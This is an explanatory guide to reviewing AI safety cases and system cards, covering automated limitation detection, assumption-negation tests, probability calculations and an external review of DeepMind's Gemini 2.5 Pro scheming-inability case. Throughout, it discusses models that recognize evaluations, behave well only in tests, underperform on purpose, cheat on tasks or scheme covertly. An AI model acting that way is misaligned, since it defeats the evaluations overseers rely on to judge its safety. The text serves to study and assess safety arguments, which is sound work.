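Researchers first automated the easiest part of the job, recognizing the limitations that authors acknowledge in their own papers. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic categorization of self-acknowledged limitations in randomized controlled trial publications*, describe a 2018 program by Kilicoglu and colleagues that used hand-written rules to pick out such sentences in clinical papers. Its F1 score was 0.80 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real limitation sentences that a program finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The program's accuracy was 91.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right 79% of the time, because only 467 of the 2,257 sentences in the dataset acknowledged a limitation. Lan and colleagues' model reached an F1 score of 0.82 on the same task and 0.70 at naming the type of limitation, such as sample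 size.

Finding a weakness that the authors don't mention is harder. For *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called LimitGen by planting serious weaknesses in papers, such as by removing an important comparison. They told each model which aspect of the paper to examine and allowed it three answers. GPT-4o named the planted weakness 52% of the time, compared with 86% for humans. Access to related papers added 12 points.

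GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones do much better with good instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. Asked in one sentence for a referee report, three leading models found 12%, 37% and 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers. In machine-learning papers, the best of the three, GPT-5.5, found 64% of the errors with the one-sentence request and 81% with 978 lines of instructions. The best systems found 84% of the machine-learning errors in the category that included contradictions between abstract and body, which are the closest match to a summary that drops a caveat. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they raised in unaltered papers were clearly false.

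A model may not open a source it has access to. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code never downloaded the papers that the astrophysicists cited, although it could have, and it caught 27% of the citation errors. A system that had to read every cited paper caught 47%. A reviewer who wants a comparison with the previous edition should therefore give the model that edition.

Other researchers have used models to propose defeaters, which a reviewer can use as candidate rebuttals. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its particle beams and one for a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had written and missed fewer than 15%. It had the most trouble raising doubts about assumptions within a claim. For example, one claim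 was that the protection system watches for the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and the model did not propose the defeater that this might be the wrong signal to watch.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a study in which eight practitioners added about 32% of the model-generated defeaters to their safety cases. About 23% of the defeaters in that study were found only by people, and about 30% only by the model.

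But experts disagree about which proposals are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) measured agreement between two experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa never exceeded 0.44. When the experts rated the reasons given for 75 defeaters, they agreed on 42, slightly fewer than chance would predict. The team's automated rater achieved an F1 of 0.84, but it learned from defeaters the experts had agreed on, and these were presumably easier to rate.

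The test closest to a search for open assumptions gave poor results. Some of the safety cases that Yu and colleagues used contained claims marked "undeveloped", meaning their authors had openly left them unsupported. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, spotted these claims inconsistently and sometimes struggled to find any. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should first try them on a document with known gaps.

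Models are most useful as second readers that collect caveats and compare the summary with the body, if they quote each sentence with its page number. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) reports that models without special guidance usually repeat the limitations that authors have already reported, which is a fault in a critic but useful for collecting flagged assumptions. Asking for too many candidates is sensible, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed assumption could undermine the review. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, the system that found the largest share of critical flaws (59–68%) also raised an unusually large number of valid points overall.

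People should still decide how much each caveat matters. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) describes four models that noticed the same discrepancy between an award-winning paper's abstract and a later section, but then rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

### Common errors

Counting hedging words is quick but unreliable. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* compares two surveys of medical papers. An automated search found a word referring to limitations in 17% of 400 papers, while reviewers who read 300 papers found acknowledged limitations in 73%. The samples differed somewhat, but the difference in method probably explains most of the gap. In the fictional risk report, a search for "might" and "cannot" would find A1 and A2 but miss the other two, which contain no hedging words.

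Assumptions are especially easy to miss in definitions. Seven of the 22 requirements that Khuu and colleagues drew from the GPT-5 card are met if the model does as well as or better than previous models, for example by deceiving users less often. OpenAI could meet all seven even if the previous models had been unsafe, so anyone who treats meeting them as evidence of safety is assuming that those models were safe enough. Software can miss such assumptions too. Lan and colleagues gathered their examples of limitations only from abstracts and from sections with headings such as "discussion" or "limitation", so their program had little chance to learn to recognize assumptions in methods sections. A reviewer can guard against this by listing every defined term, threshold and exclusion, and asking whether the conclusion would change if any of them were different.

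Readers can also mistake a long limitations section for a thorough one. Guo found that Claude models from Opus 5 onwards listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50–67% of their reviews, up from 18% for Opus 4.6. But authors can be honest about minor weaknesses and still leave out the one that matters. The number of limitations that the authors connect to a particular conclusion is a better guide to thoroughness than the length of the section. None of the 400 medical papers in the automated survey discussed how a limitation could affect its conclusion.

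## Working out how much the conclusion depends on each assumption

A table of caveats like the one for A1 to A4 can run to dozens of rows for a real system card, and most of the caveats won't matter much. A reviewer can find the assumptions that the conclusion depends on most by supposing each one is false and asking what would change.

### The negation test

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed this test for US Army planners. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) count an assumption as important "if its negation would lead to significant changes" in an organization's plans. They applied the test to a draft of Army doctrine. The draft assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but it would operate in much the same way if it fought alone, so the assumption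 did not count as important. The draft also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption did count as important, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if the weapons were ineffective.

The team found 23 assumptions in the doctrine, 15 stated by the Army and eight unstated. Looking back at the nine it printed as examples, the team judged only the unstated ones arguably important. This is one case from one organization, but it is a good reason to run the test on unstated assumptions as well as stated ones.

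In a safety document, a failed assumption can make the conclusion false without changing the decision. Suppose the developer in the fictional risk report releases a model only if the yearly chance of a serious incident is below 1 in 500. If a failure of A3 raised the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 700, the published conclusion would be false but the developer would still release the model. If a failure of A2 raised it to 1 in 20, the decision would change too. METR in effect ran a negation test on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it recalculated the time horizon without the broken tasks, which changed the estimate but not the risk assessment.

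The result also depends on how badly the assumption fails. A1 is false whether the tests missed a small part of the model's ability or half of it. A reviewer should choose a realistic failure and write down its size, because almost any assumption's failure would change the conclusion if it were extreme enough.

### Adding the chance of failure

The negation test leaves out how likely the failure is. The calculation that includes it is the general form of the earlier example with 95% and 80%:

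P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(C|A) is the probability of C if assumption A holds, and P(C|not A) is its probability if A fails. C can be a conclusion or an event. For the fictional report, let C be a serious incident within the year, and take the published 0.001 as its probability if A2 holds. Suppose a reviewer thinks A2 has a 90% chance of holding, and that a model which behaves well only in tests would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing an incident. The total risk is then:

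0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

This is about six times the published figure and three times the developer's limit. The second term accounts for roughly 85% of it. If the developer ran more tests of the same kind and cut the first figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall only to 0.0051.

The argument that a flaw in the reasoning can outweigh a tiny calculated risk comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2008). They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between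 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many papers have flaws that don't require retraction.

One of their real examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it could produce "strange matter", which might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but anyone able to check would find that the Earth had survived,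 whatever the risk. They repaired the argument and put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was flawed, but its conclusion may well have been right, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk when A fails.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. A probability that small adds almost nothing to the total risk, which comes almost entirely from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

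AI developers don't publish figures anywhere near that small. The correction still matters for them because they often think the assumptions they flag have much more than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. It also applies to arguments that AI is dangerous. A forecaster might give catastrophe a 90% chance if some assumption holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the assumption has an 80% chance of holding, the overall chance of catastrophe is 74%. Doubt about an assumption usually moves an extreme estimate towards the middle, whether the estimate started high or low.

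### Several assumptions together

The figure of 0.0059 still depends on A1, A3 and A4 being true. Suppose each of the four assumptions has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the others fail. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

If the assumptions aren't independent, the probability that all four hold could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if no two ever fail together, because the four 10% chances of failure add up to 40%, and 90% if they always fail together, because there is then only a single 10% chance of failure. The failures of A1 and A2 probably overlap, since a model that recognizes tests and underperforms on purpose would make both assumptions false. That overlap alone would raise the probability somewhat above 66%.

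Safety engineers call the calculation behind the lower bound the "sum of doubts". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it, along with simple multiplication, to part of a draft safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The part concerned whether a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days, and it had seven components. To be 95% confident in that claim by either method, one would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. (They state that the sum of doubts is exact when the doubts are independent. It is actually exact when no two of them can be true at once.)

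The 66% is the probability that all four assumptions hold, not the probability that the fictional model is safe, because the model may well cause no incident even if one of them fails. Suppose, pessimistically, that any failure raised the yearly risk to 1 in 20. The total risk would be 0.66 × 0.001 + 0.34 × 0.05, or about 1.8%. The chance of a year without a serious incident would then be about 98%, despite the one in three chance that at least one assumption fails. But a risk of 1.8% is still 18 times the figure the developer published. Replacing 66% with the bounds of 60% and 90% gives risks of 2.1% and 0.6%, both above the developer's limit.

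Multiplication can also make a sound argument look weak. Barrett and colleagues point out that every added claim with any doubt attached lowers the product, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse. A developer that flagged ten assumptions would look less safe than one that flagged two and kept quiet about the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, used to recommend multiplication and now advise against it as a general method, because the right calculation depends on how the parts of an argument fit together. They illustrate this with three supporting claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

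| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nothing is known about how their failures are related | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% for the second claim given the first and 95% for the third given both | 76% |
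| Each rules out doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

The last row describes, for example, software that engineers have both tested and analysed line by line, where a fault survives only if every check misses it. The checks must be independent, so two evaluations that the same model could recognize as tests would not qualify.

Critics of arguments for catastrophe sometimes divide the argument into stages and multiply the stages' probabilities. This is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. Six stages at 70% each give 12%, but if the last five rise to 90% on that assumption, the product is 41%. Any other route to the same outcome would add to its total probability. A developer can make the same mistake when it multiplies the probabilities of the steps an attacker must complete. Five steps at 10%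 each give a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. But an attacker who has completed the first step is probably skilled, and if that raises the chance of each remaining step to 50%, the chance of success is about 1 in 160.

### The preface paradox

An author who makes enough claims can be confident in each one and still expect at least one to be wrong. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book but writes in the preface that some of them are bound to be false, because readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books. The statements in the book and the statement in the preface cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively concludes that each belief is rational on its own but the whole set is not, so an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them.

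This is much less strange if belief comes in degrees. If a book contains 300 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. The author can be confident in each statement and still be about 95% sure that the book contains an error.

A blanket caveat in a system card is a preface of this kind. "This document may contain errors" is fair to say about several hundred separate test results, and it gives readers little reason to doubt any particular one. A history book can likewise still be reliable if one date is wrong. But when a conclusion needs every step of an argument to hold, an author who writes that at least one step is probably wrong has conceded that the argument probably fails, and cannot then use it to support the conclusion.

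A blanket caveat doesn't concede a doubt about A2, because readers can't tell from it that A2 is the weak point. The caveat would be more useful with a number attached. If a developer wrote "we expect one in 20 arguments like this one to contain a serious mistake", that would supply a value for P(not A), where A is the soundness of the whole argument. This value would also cover hidden assumptions, which a calculation based only on the flagged ones leaves out.

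### Choosing what to test first

RAND built the negation test into assumption-based planning, a five-step procedure for checking an existing plan. Planners list the important assumptions, then look for events that could plausibly break each one within the period the plan covers. For the vulnerable assumptions, they choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption weakening. They also plan shaping actions to influence whether these assumptions hold, and hedging actions to prepare in case they fail.

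In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar renamed the important assumptions "load-bearing" and illustrated the method with a dinner for two. The assumption that the guest can come is load-bearing for any such dinner, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable deserve attention first.

In the fictional report, A4 is vulnerable because someone could easily release better tools within the year. A useful signpost would be a public tool that lets the model finish tasks it failed in testing. The developer could hedge by preparing stronger safeguards now. For A1, more elicitation would be a shaping action. If there are too many assumptions to pursue, Dewar and colleagues advise planners to err on the side of keeping them, and to drop important ones only with the authority of the organization's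 leaders. There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term could prove that it does, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful.

Decision theorists measure the worth of a test by the value of information, the most that a decision-maker should give up to learn something before choosing. Assumption-based planning doesn't include this measure. Suppose that releasing the fictional model is worth 1 unit and a serious incident loses 500, which fits the developer's limit of 1 in 500. With a risk of 0.0059, release has an expected value of 1 − 500 × 0.0059, or about −2 units, so the developer should hold the model back, which has a value of 0.

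Now suppose a study could establish for certain whether A2 holds. There is a 90% chance that it does, and release would then be worth 1 − 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 units. Otherwise the developer would hold the model back, for a value of 0. The study is therefore worth up to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 units, nearly half the benefit of releasing the model.

Even if A3 had just a 60% chance of holding, its failure would raise the risk only to 1 in 700. Whether or not A3 holds, the developer would release the model if A2 were secure and hold it back while A2 remained in doubt. So although A3 is less likely to hold than A2, finding out whether it holds would not change this decision.

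Real tests are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value, sometimes to zero. A test for evaluation awareness might catch 80% of the cases where A2 fails and give a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it holds. If the model passed, the developer could raise its confidence in A2 from 90% to 97.6%, which would bring the risk down to 0.0022, still slightly over the limit. The developer would hold the model back whatever the result, so it would have no reason to run this test on its own. If the test caught 95% of failures, a pass would bring the risk down to 0.0013, and the test would be worth nearly 0.3 units.

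Barrett and colleagues offer a simpler score for deciding which doubt about a safety case to investigate first. They begin with any doubts that threaten the logic of the argument or would force the developer to restructure it. They score each remaining doubt by adding the probability that it is justified to the gain in overall confidence from refuting it, then dividing by the effort needed. In their example, the doubt about whether monitoring would catch new attacks in time scored (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The doubt about whether managers would obey the shutdown procedure scored (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85.

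The score's weakness is that it adds probability and impact. A doubt with a 90% chance of being justified but no effect on confidence would score 1.5 for the same effort as the first doubt, and so would rank at the top. The team recommends trying different weights for the terms, which would help. Multiplying probability by impact would be closer to the value of information, because a doubt with no impact would then score zero.

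### If the probabilities are guesses

The main objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the numbers. There is no long record of similar models to show how often an assumption like A2 fails, and the risk when it does fail is even harder to estimate. A made-up 90% can look like a measurement once it is in a formula. Bloomfield and Rushby use the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to illustrate the harm this can do. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates, while engineers had serious concerns that they had not expressed as numbers. Their earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), treats probabilities as useful mainly for less critical systems and for assessing leftover doubts.

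Describing probabilities in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. A developer has to make some judgment about A2 anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the *Challenger* decision, argues that there is no alternative to rough, contested probabilities when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. A developer that publishes 0.001 without conditions is also guessing that A2 is certain or makes no difference.

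Often a reviewer can avoid choosing a single number. The table below gives the yearly risk for a range of guesses about A2:

| Chance that A2 holds | Risk if it fails: 1 in 100 | Risk if it fails: 1 in 20 | Risk if it fails: 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28% | 1.08% | 4.08% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 0.59% | 2.09% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.30% |

Only three of the nine combinations fall below the developer's limit of 0.2%, and all nine exceed the published figure of 0.1%.

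The reviewer can also calculate the break-even value, at which the decision changes. If the risk when A2 fails is 1 in 20, the developer needs to be about 98% sure of A2 to release the model. Two reviewers who put the chance that A2 holds at 80% and 95% should therefore both decide against release. If the developer is 90% sure of A2, the risk when A2 fails would have to be no more than about 1 in 90 for the model to be released.

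Ord and colleagues used a break-even value to assess the Large Hadron Collider. For illustration, they set the acceptable limit at 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw in its safety report at 1 in 10,000. To stay within that limit, the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the report were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They said that anyone relying on the report needed to argue that the chance was that low, though they did not claim to know the true figure themselves.

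Critics replied that this reasoning could forbid everything, since no one can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. A reviewer should likewise describe how a failure of the assumption would lead to harm before estimating P(C|not A). This is easy enough for A2. The model could recognize its tests, behave well in them, and then do something harmful in use that the testers never saw.

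When the plausible range for an assumption includes its break-even value, the comparison doesn't settle whether the conclusion holds. If a reviewer thought A2 had between a 95% and a 99.5% chance of holding, the developer might or might not be right to release the model. Reporting the 98% break-even value is then most useful, so that decision-makers know how sure of A2 they would need to be.

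## Deciding whether a flagged doubt has been answered in a safety case

A reviewer who finds that a conclusion depends on A2 still has to decide whether the developer has dealt with the doubt about A2. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, has one of the strictest sets of rules for deciding this. The method comes from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialize in software for critical systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft.

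### Every doubt becomes a defeater

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the developer has attended to every identified doubt and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, and a developer may leave one unresolved after examining it and consciously deciding to do so. The case is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts nobody has found, or if the developer knows of a doubt and has not consciously addressed it, so ignoring even one flagged assumption is enough to miss the standard.

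Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to record a doubt. Anyone who has one adds it to the diagram of the argument as a defeater, pointing at the part it threatens. It can start out as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", but someone must later investigate it. There are four possible results:

- Refuted: argument or evidence shows that the defeater is false, and the original claim stands.
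- Sustained: the defeater is true, so the developer must change the argument and perhaps the system.
- Addressed: the developer has made those changes and keeps the defeater on file as a comment.
- Accepted as a residual doubt: the developer judges the flaw insignificant and justifies that judgment.

A claim threatened by a defeater counts as "unsupported" until the developer refutes the defeater, addresses it or justifies accepting it. Every claim that depends on that claim is also unsupported, up to the top-level claim. Strong evidence elsewhere in the case does not change this. In the fictional risk report, the sentence "We cannot exclude that the model recognized some tests" would be a defeater for the claim that the model will not cause harm on its own initiative. Until the developer resolved that defeater, the headline figure of 1 in 1,000 would be unsupported too.

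Even a sustained defeater normally leaves a claim unsupported rather than false, because a conclusion can still be true when one argument for it fails.

Under these rules, a claim counts as true if the authors label it an assumption, and a defeater counts as harmless if they label it a residual doubt. They are supposed to justify each label, but the software that Bloomfield and colleagues use to apply the rules cannot check whether the justification is sound. A developer could clear every doubt in a diagram just by relabeling it, so a reviewer should read the reasons given for each label.

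An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Most doubts that developers flag about their own tests are undercutting. For example, if a model recognized that it was being tested, its good behavior in the tests is poor evidence of how it will behave in use, but that doesn't show that it will behave badly.

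### Doubts a developer may leave standing

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a developer that accepts a residual doubt to show that its risk is below some threshold for concern. The risk combines the likelihood that the developer has misjudged the doubt with the worst possible consequences. A doubt above the threshold is "significant", and the developer must eliminate or reduce it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts might together exceed it, so ten might be acceptable while 100 might not be. Minor doubts can remain in the final case only if their number and combined severity are "manageable". "Negligible" doubts, such as a program's warnings about coding style, can also remain, because they are trivial even in large numbers.

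Suppose the fictional developer uses its limit of 1 in 500 as the threshold. A failure of A3 would raise the yearly risk to 1 in 700, which is below the limit, so the doubt about A3 is minor. The doubt about A2 brings the total risk to about three times the limit, so it is significant and the developer cannot simply accept it.

One objection is that no AI developer could meet the full standard. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence needs a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and they explain why using aviation as an example. Regulators allow no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. Proving an aircraft safe by testing alone would therefore take around 115,000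 years. Engineers can certify aircraft because the design and the checks on it already give them good reason to believe that the software has few or no critical faults.

Nobody understands a large AI model that well. Feakins and colleagues also criticize existing AI safety cases for relying mainly on tests at the time of release. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the planes didn't crash in tests.

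A standard that every AI safety case fails would not help anyone choose between them. But a reviewer can still apply the standard's part about known doubts, because checking whether the developer investigated a doubt it raised doesn't require a theory of how the model works.

### Arguing by elimination

Most safety cases present an argument that a system is safe and treat defeaters as challenges to that argument. Eliminative argumentation instead starts with the claim that the system is unsafe and aims to refute every reason for believing it. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider as a successful modern use.

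An eliminative safety case makes unanswered doubts harder to overlook. Its main argument consists of refuting doubts, so a doubt without a refutation leaves an obvious gap. In an ordinary safety case, an author can put a doubt in the limitations section and the main argument will still read smoothly.

An eliminative argument's conclusion holds only if its list of reasons for doubt is complete, and a hidden assumption won't be on the list. Similarly, in an ordinary safety case, a developer that argues for safety one hazard at a time must also show that it has found all the hazards. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state this as a separate claim. Assurance 2.0 allows eliminative arguments but relies mainly on positive ones, and it uses defeaters to guard against confirmation bias.

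### The dispute over numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016) give reasons not to treat a doubt as answered once a calculation gives a high enough level of confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the two NASA researchers examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Each technique's inventors had usually supported it with one worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then looked for variations that gave implausible answers, and found them for most of the techniques.

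They argue that one good example cannot show that a technique is reliable, but one bad result is a reason to doubt it, so the inventors have to prove that it works, which would take controlled experiments or historical studies. Until then, they say, nobody should recommend these figures as part of the case for putting a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques failed because they combined measuring confidence in an argument with checking that it is sound. Assurance 2.0 checks the logic first and calculates confidence only for arguments that pass. The resulting figures, they say, mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing arguments, or parts of one argument.

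This reply was incomplete. In 2024 they had not yet tried their own method, which multiplies confidences or sums doubts, on Graydon and Holloway's examples, and they have since stopped recommending it for general use. They report that their newer method avoids the known counterexamples, but avoiding them is not experimental evidence that safety engineers get trustworthy results with the method.

A confidence figure can help a reviewer decide which doubt to examine first, but it doesn't answer the doubt. If a developer responds to the doubt about A2 with "we are 97% confident", the reviewer should ask what the developer would have expected to see if A2 were false.

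### Five levels of answer

Assurance 2.0 specifies when a developer has dealt with a doubt, but it doesn't grade the answers that fall short. The five levels below are this reference's own ordering. The examples all concern the doubt about A2 in the fictional report.

| Level | What the developer does | Example | Status in Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: mentioned only | States the doubt and moves on | "We cannot exclude that the model recognized some tests." | Not investigated, so the claim is unsupported |
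| 1: argued without evidence | Gives a reason to discount the doubt, but no data | "Our tests look like ordinary use, so recognition is unlikely." | The claim is still unsupported |
| 2: effect bounded | Shows how far the conclusion could change if the assumption failed | Shows that the yearly risk would be at most 1 in 600 even if A2 failed | Can be a residual doubt if the effect is small enough |
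| 3: tested | Looks for evidence that the assumption is false | Runs a check that catches 95% of models that behave well only in tests, and the model passes | Refuted, if the evidence is strong enough |
| 4: no longer needed | Narrows the claim, or adds a safeguard that covers the failure | Releases the model only for work in which it cannot act on its own | Addressed, once the case includes the change |

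Arguing for an assumption without evidence is better than only mentioning it, because a reviewer can check the argument. Either way, the assumption is still open unless the conclusion allows for the possibility that it may be false.

METR bounded the effect of cheating on its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by recalculating the estimate with cheating attempts counted as successes. A bound can be enough to make a decision even if it contradicts the published conclusion. If the risk could not exceed 1 in 600, the fictional developer could release the model under its limit of 1 in 500, but it would have to correct its published figure of 1 in 1,000. The developer would also need evidence for the bound, or its argument would still be unsupported.

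METR's reading of the failed runs was a test, because it could have shown (and did show) that some tasks were broken. For evidence to answer a doubt, it should be much more likely if the assumption is true than if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures of this, including one from codebreaking in the Second World War, where E is the evidence and C the claim:

weight of evidence = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

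Suppose a model that behaves well everywhere passes an ordinary behavior test 99% of the time, and one that behaves well only in tests passes it 95% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is about 1.04, so a pass would raise a reviewer's confidence in A2 from 90% to only 90.4%. If the check in the table gave a false alarm for 10% of models that behave well everywhere, its pass rates would be 90% and 5%, a ratio of 18, and a pass would raise confidence from 90% to 99.4%. So a developer that responds to the doubt about A2 with more ordinary behavior tests has hardly tested A2.

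Anthropic reached the top level in its September system card when it applied protections against chemical and biological weapons without having settled whether its model required them. Its decision no longer depended on the answer to that question, but it did depend on the protections working, and a reviewer should examine that assumption in the same way.

Narrowing a claim can also leave the doubt for someone else to resolve. The claim "If assumption A2 holds, the risk is below 1 in 1,000" doesn't depend on A2 being true, but a manager who releases the model because of that claim is still relying on A2. The reviewer should therefore judge how fully the doubt has been answered separately for the conclusion and for the decision.

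The levels classify answers by kind, not quality, so a tight bound can be more useful than a poor test. Not every doubt needs an answer at the highest level. For A3, a well-supported bound of 1 in 700 would be enough for the release decision.

### DeepMind's scheming-inability case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. The conclusion follows if the argument's two main premises are true. The first is that, to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly a usable knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, which DeepMind supported with tests of both.

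*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately, and between them spotted many of the main problems at that stage. Unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, they had little contact with the developer. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

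Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence by asking whether the test results would be more expected if each claim were true than if it were false. They gave verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. Their ratings for situational awareness were also moderate for the behavior measured and weak for the ability in general, and the safety case needs the broader claim in both areas.

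Part of the problem was that the tests were less varied than they looked. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests followed one pattern, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. The tests also mainly examined the model by itself, whereas a model in use has tools, stored memory and other software around it.

The review lists 20 defeaters and marks ten as already noted by DeepMind. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that the tests might be too specific to generalize and that its human comparison data were sparse and noisy. It had also acknowledged that the model might have scored badly because of poor elicitation or because it recognized the tests. These two possibilities are real examples of the doubts about A1 and A2.

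The reviewers report that DeepMind called its own defeaters important but said the case would still hold in the near future. They assumed that DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual risks, but found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. DeepMind's answer to the possibility that the model had underperformed on purpose is at level 0, because the reviewers found no argument against that possibility, no countermeasure and no calculation of how much it would matter.

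Another premise reaches level 1. DeepMind claimed that people under its normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labeled its support "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people. They judged this an intuitive analogy.

DeepMind narrowed its claim in one respect by limiting the case to immediate successors of the model within four months. This partly answers doubts about future tools, like the one about A4. But DeepMind named no measurable sign that the case had expired, so a sudden improvement in tools could undermine the argument before the four months ended.

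The reviewers' counterexamples to the premise about human oversight vary in strength. DeepMind had not defined severe harm for the case, so the reviewers set their own financial threshold at $1 billion. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Nobody had hidden anything, which suggests that severe harm doesn't require great stealth. The other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was well below the threshold.

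In DeepMind's defense, the reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own defeaters, and they praise DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They could list ten defeaters as already noted only because DeepMind had published them. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

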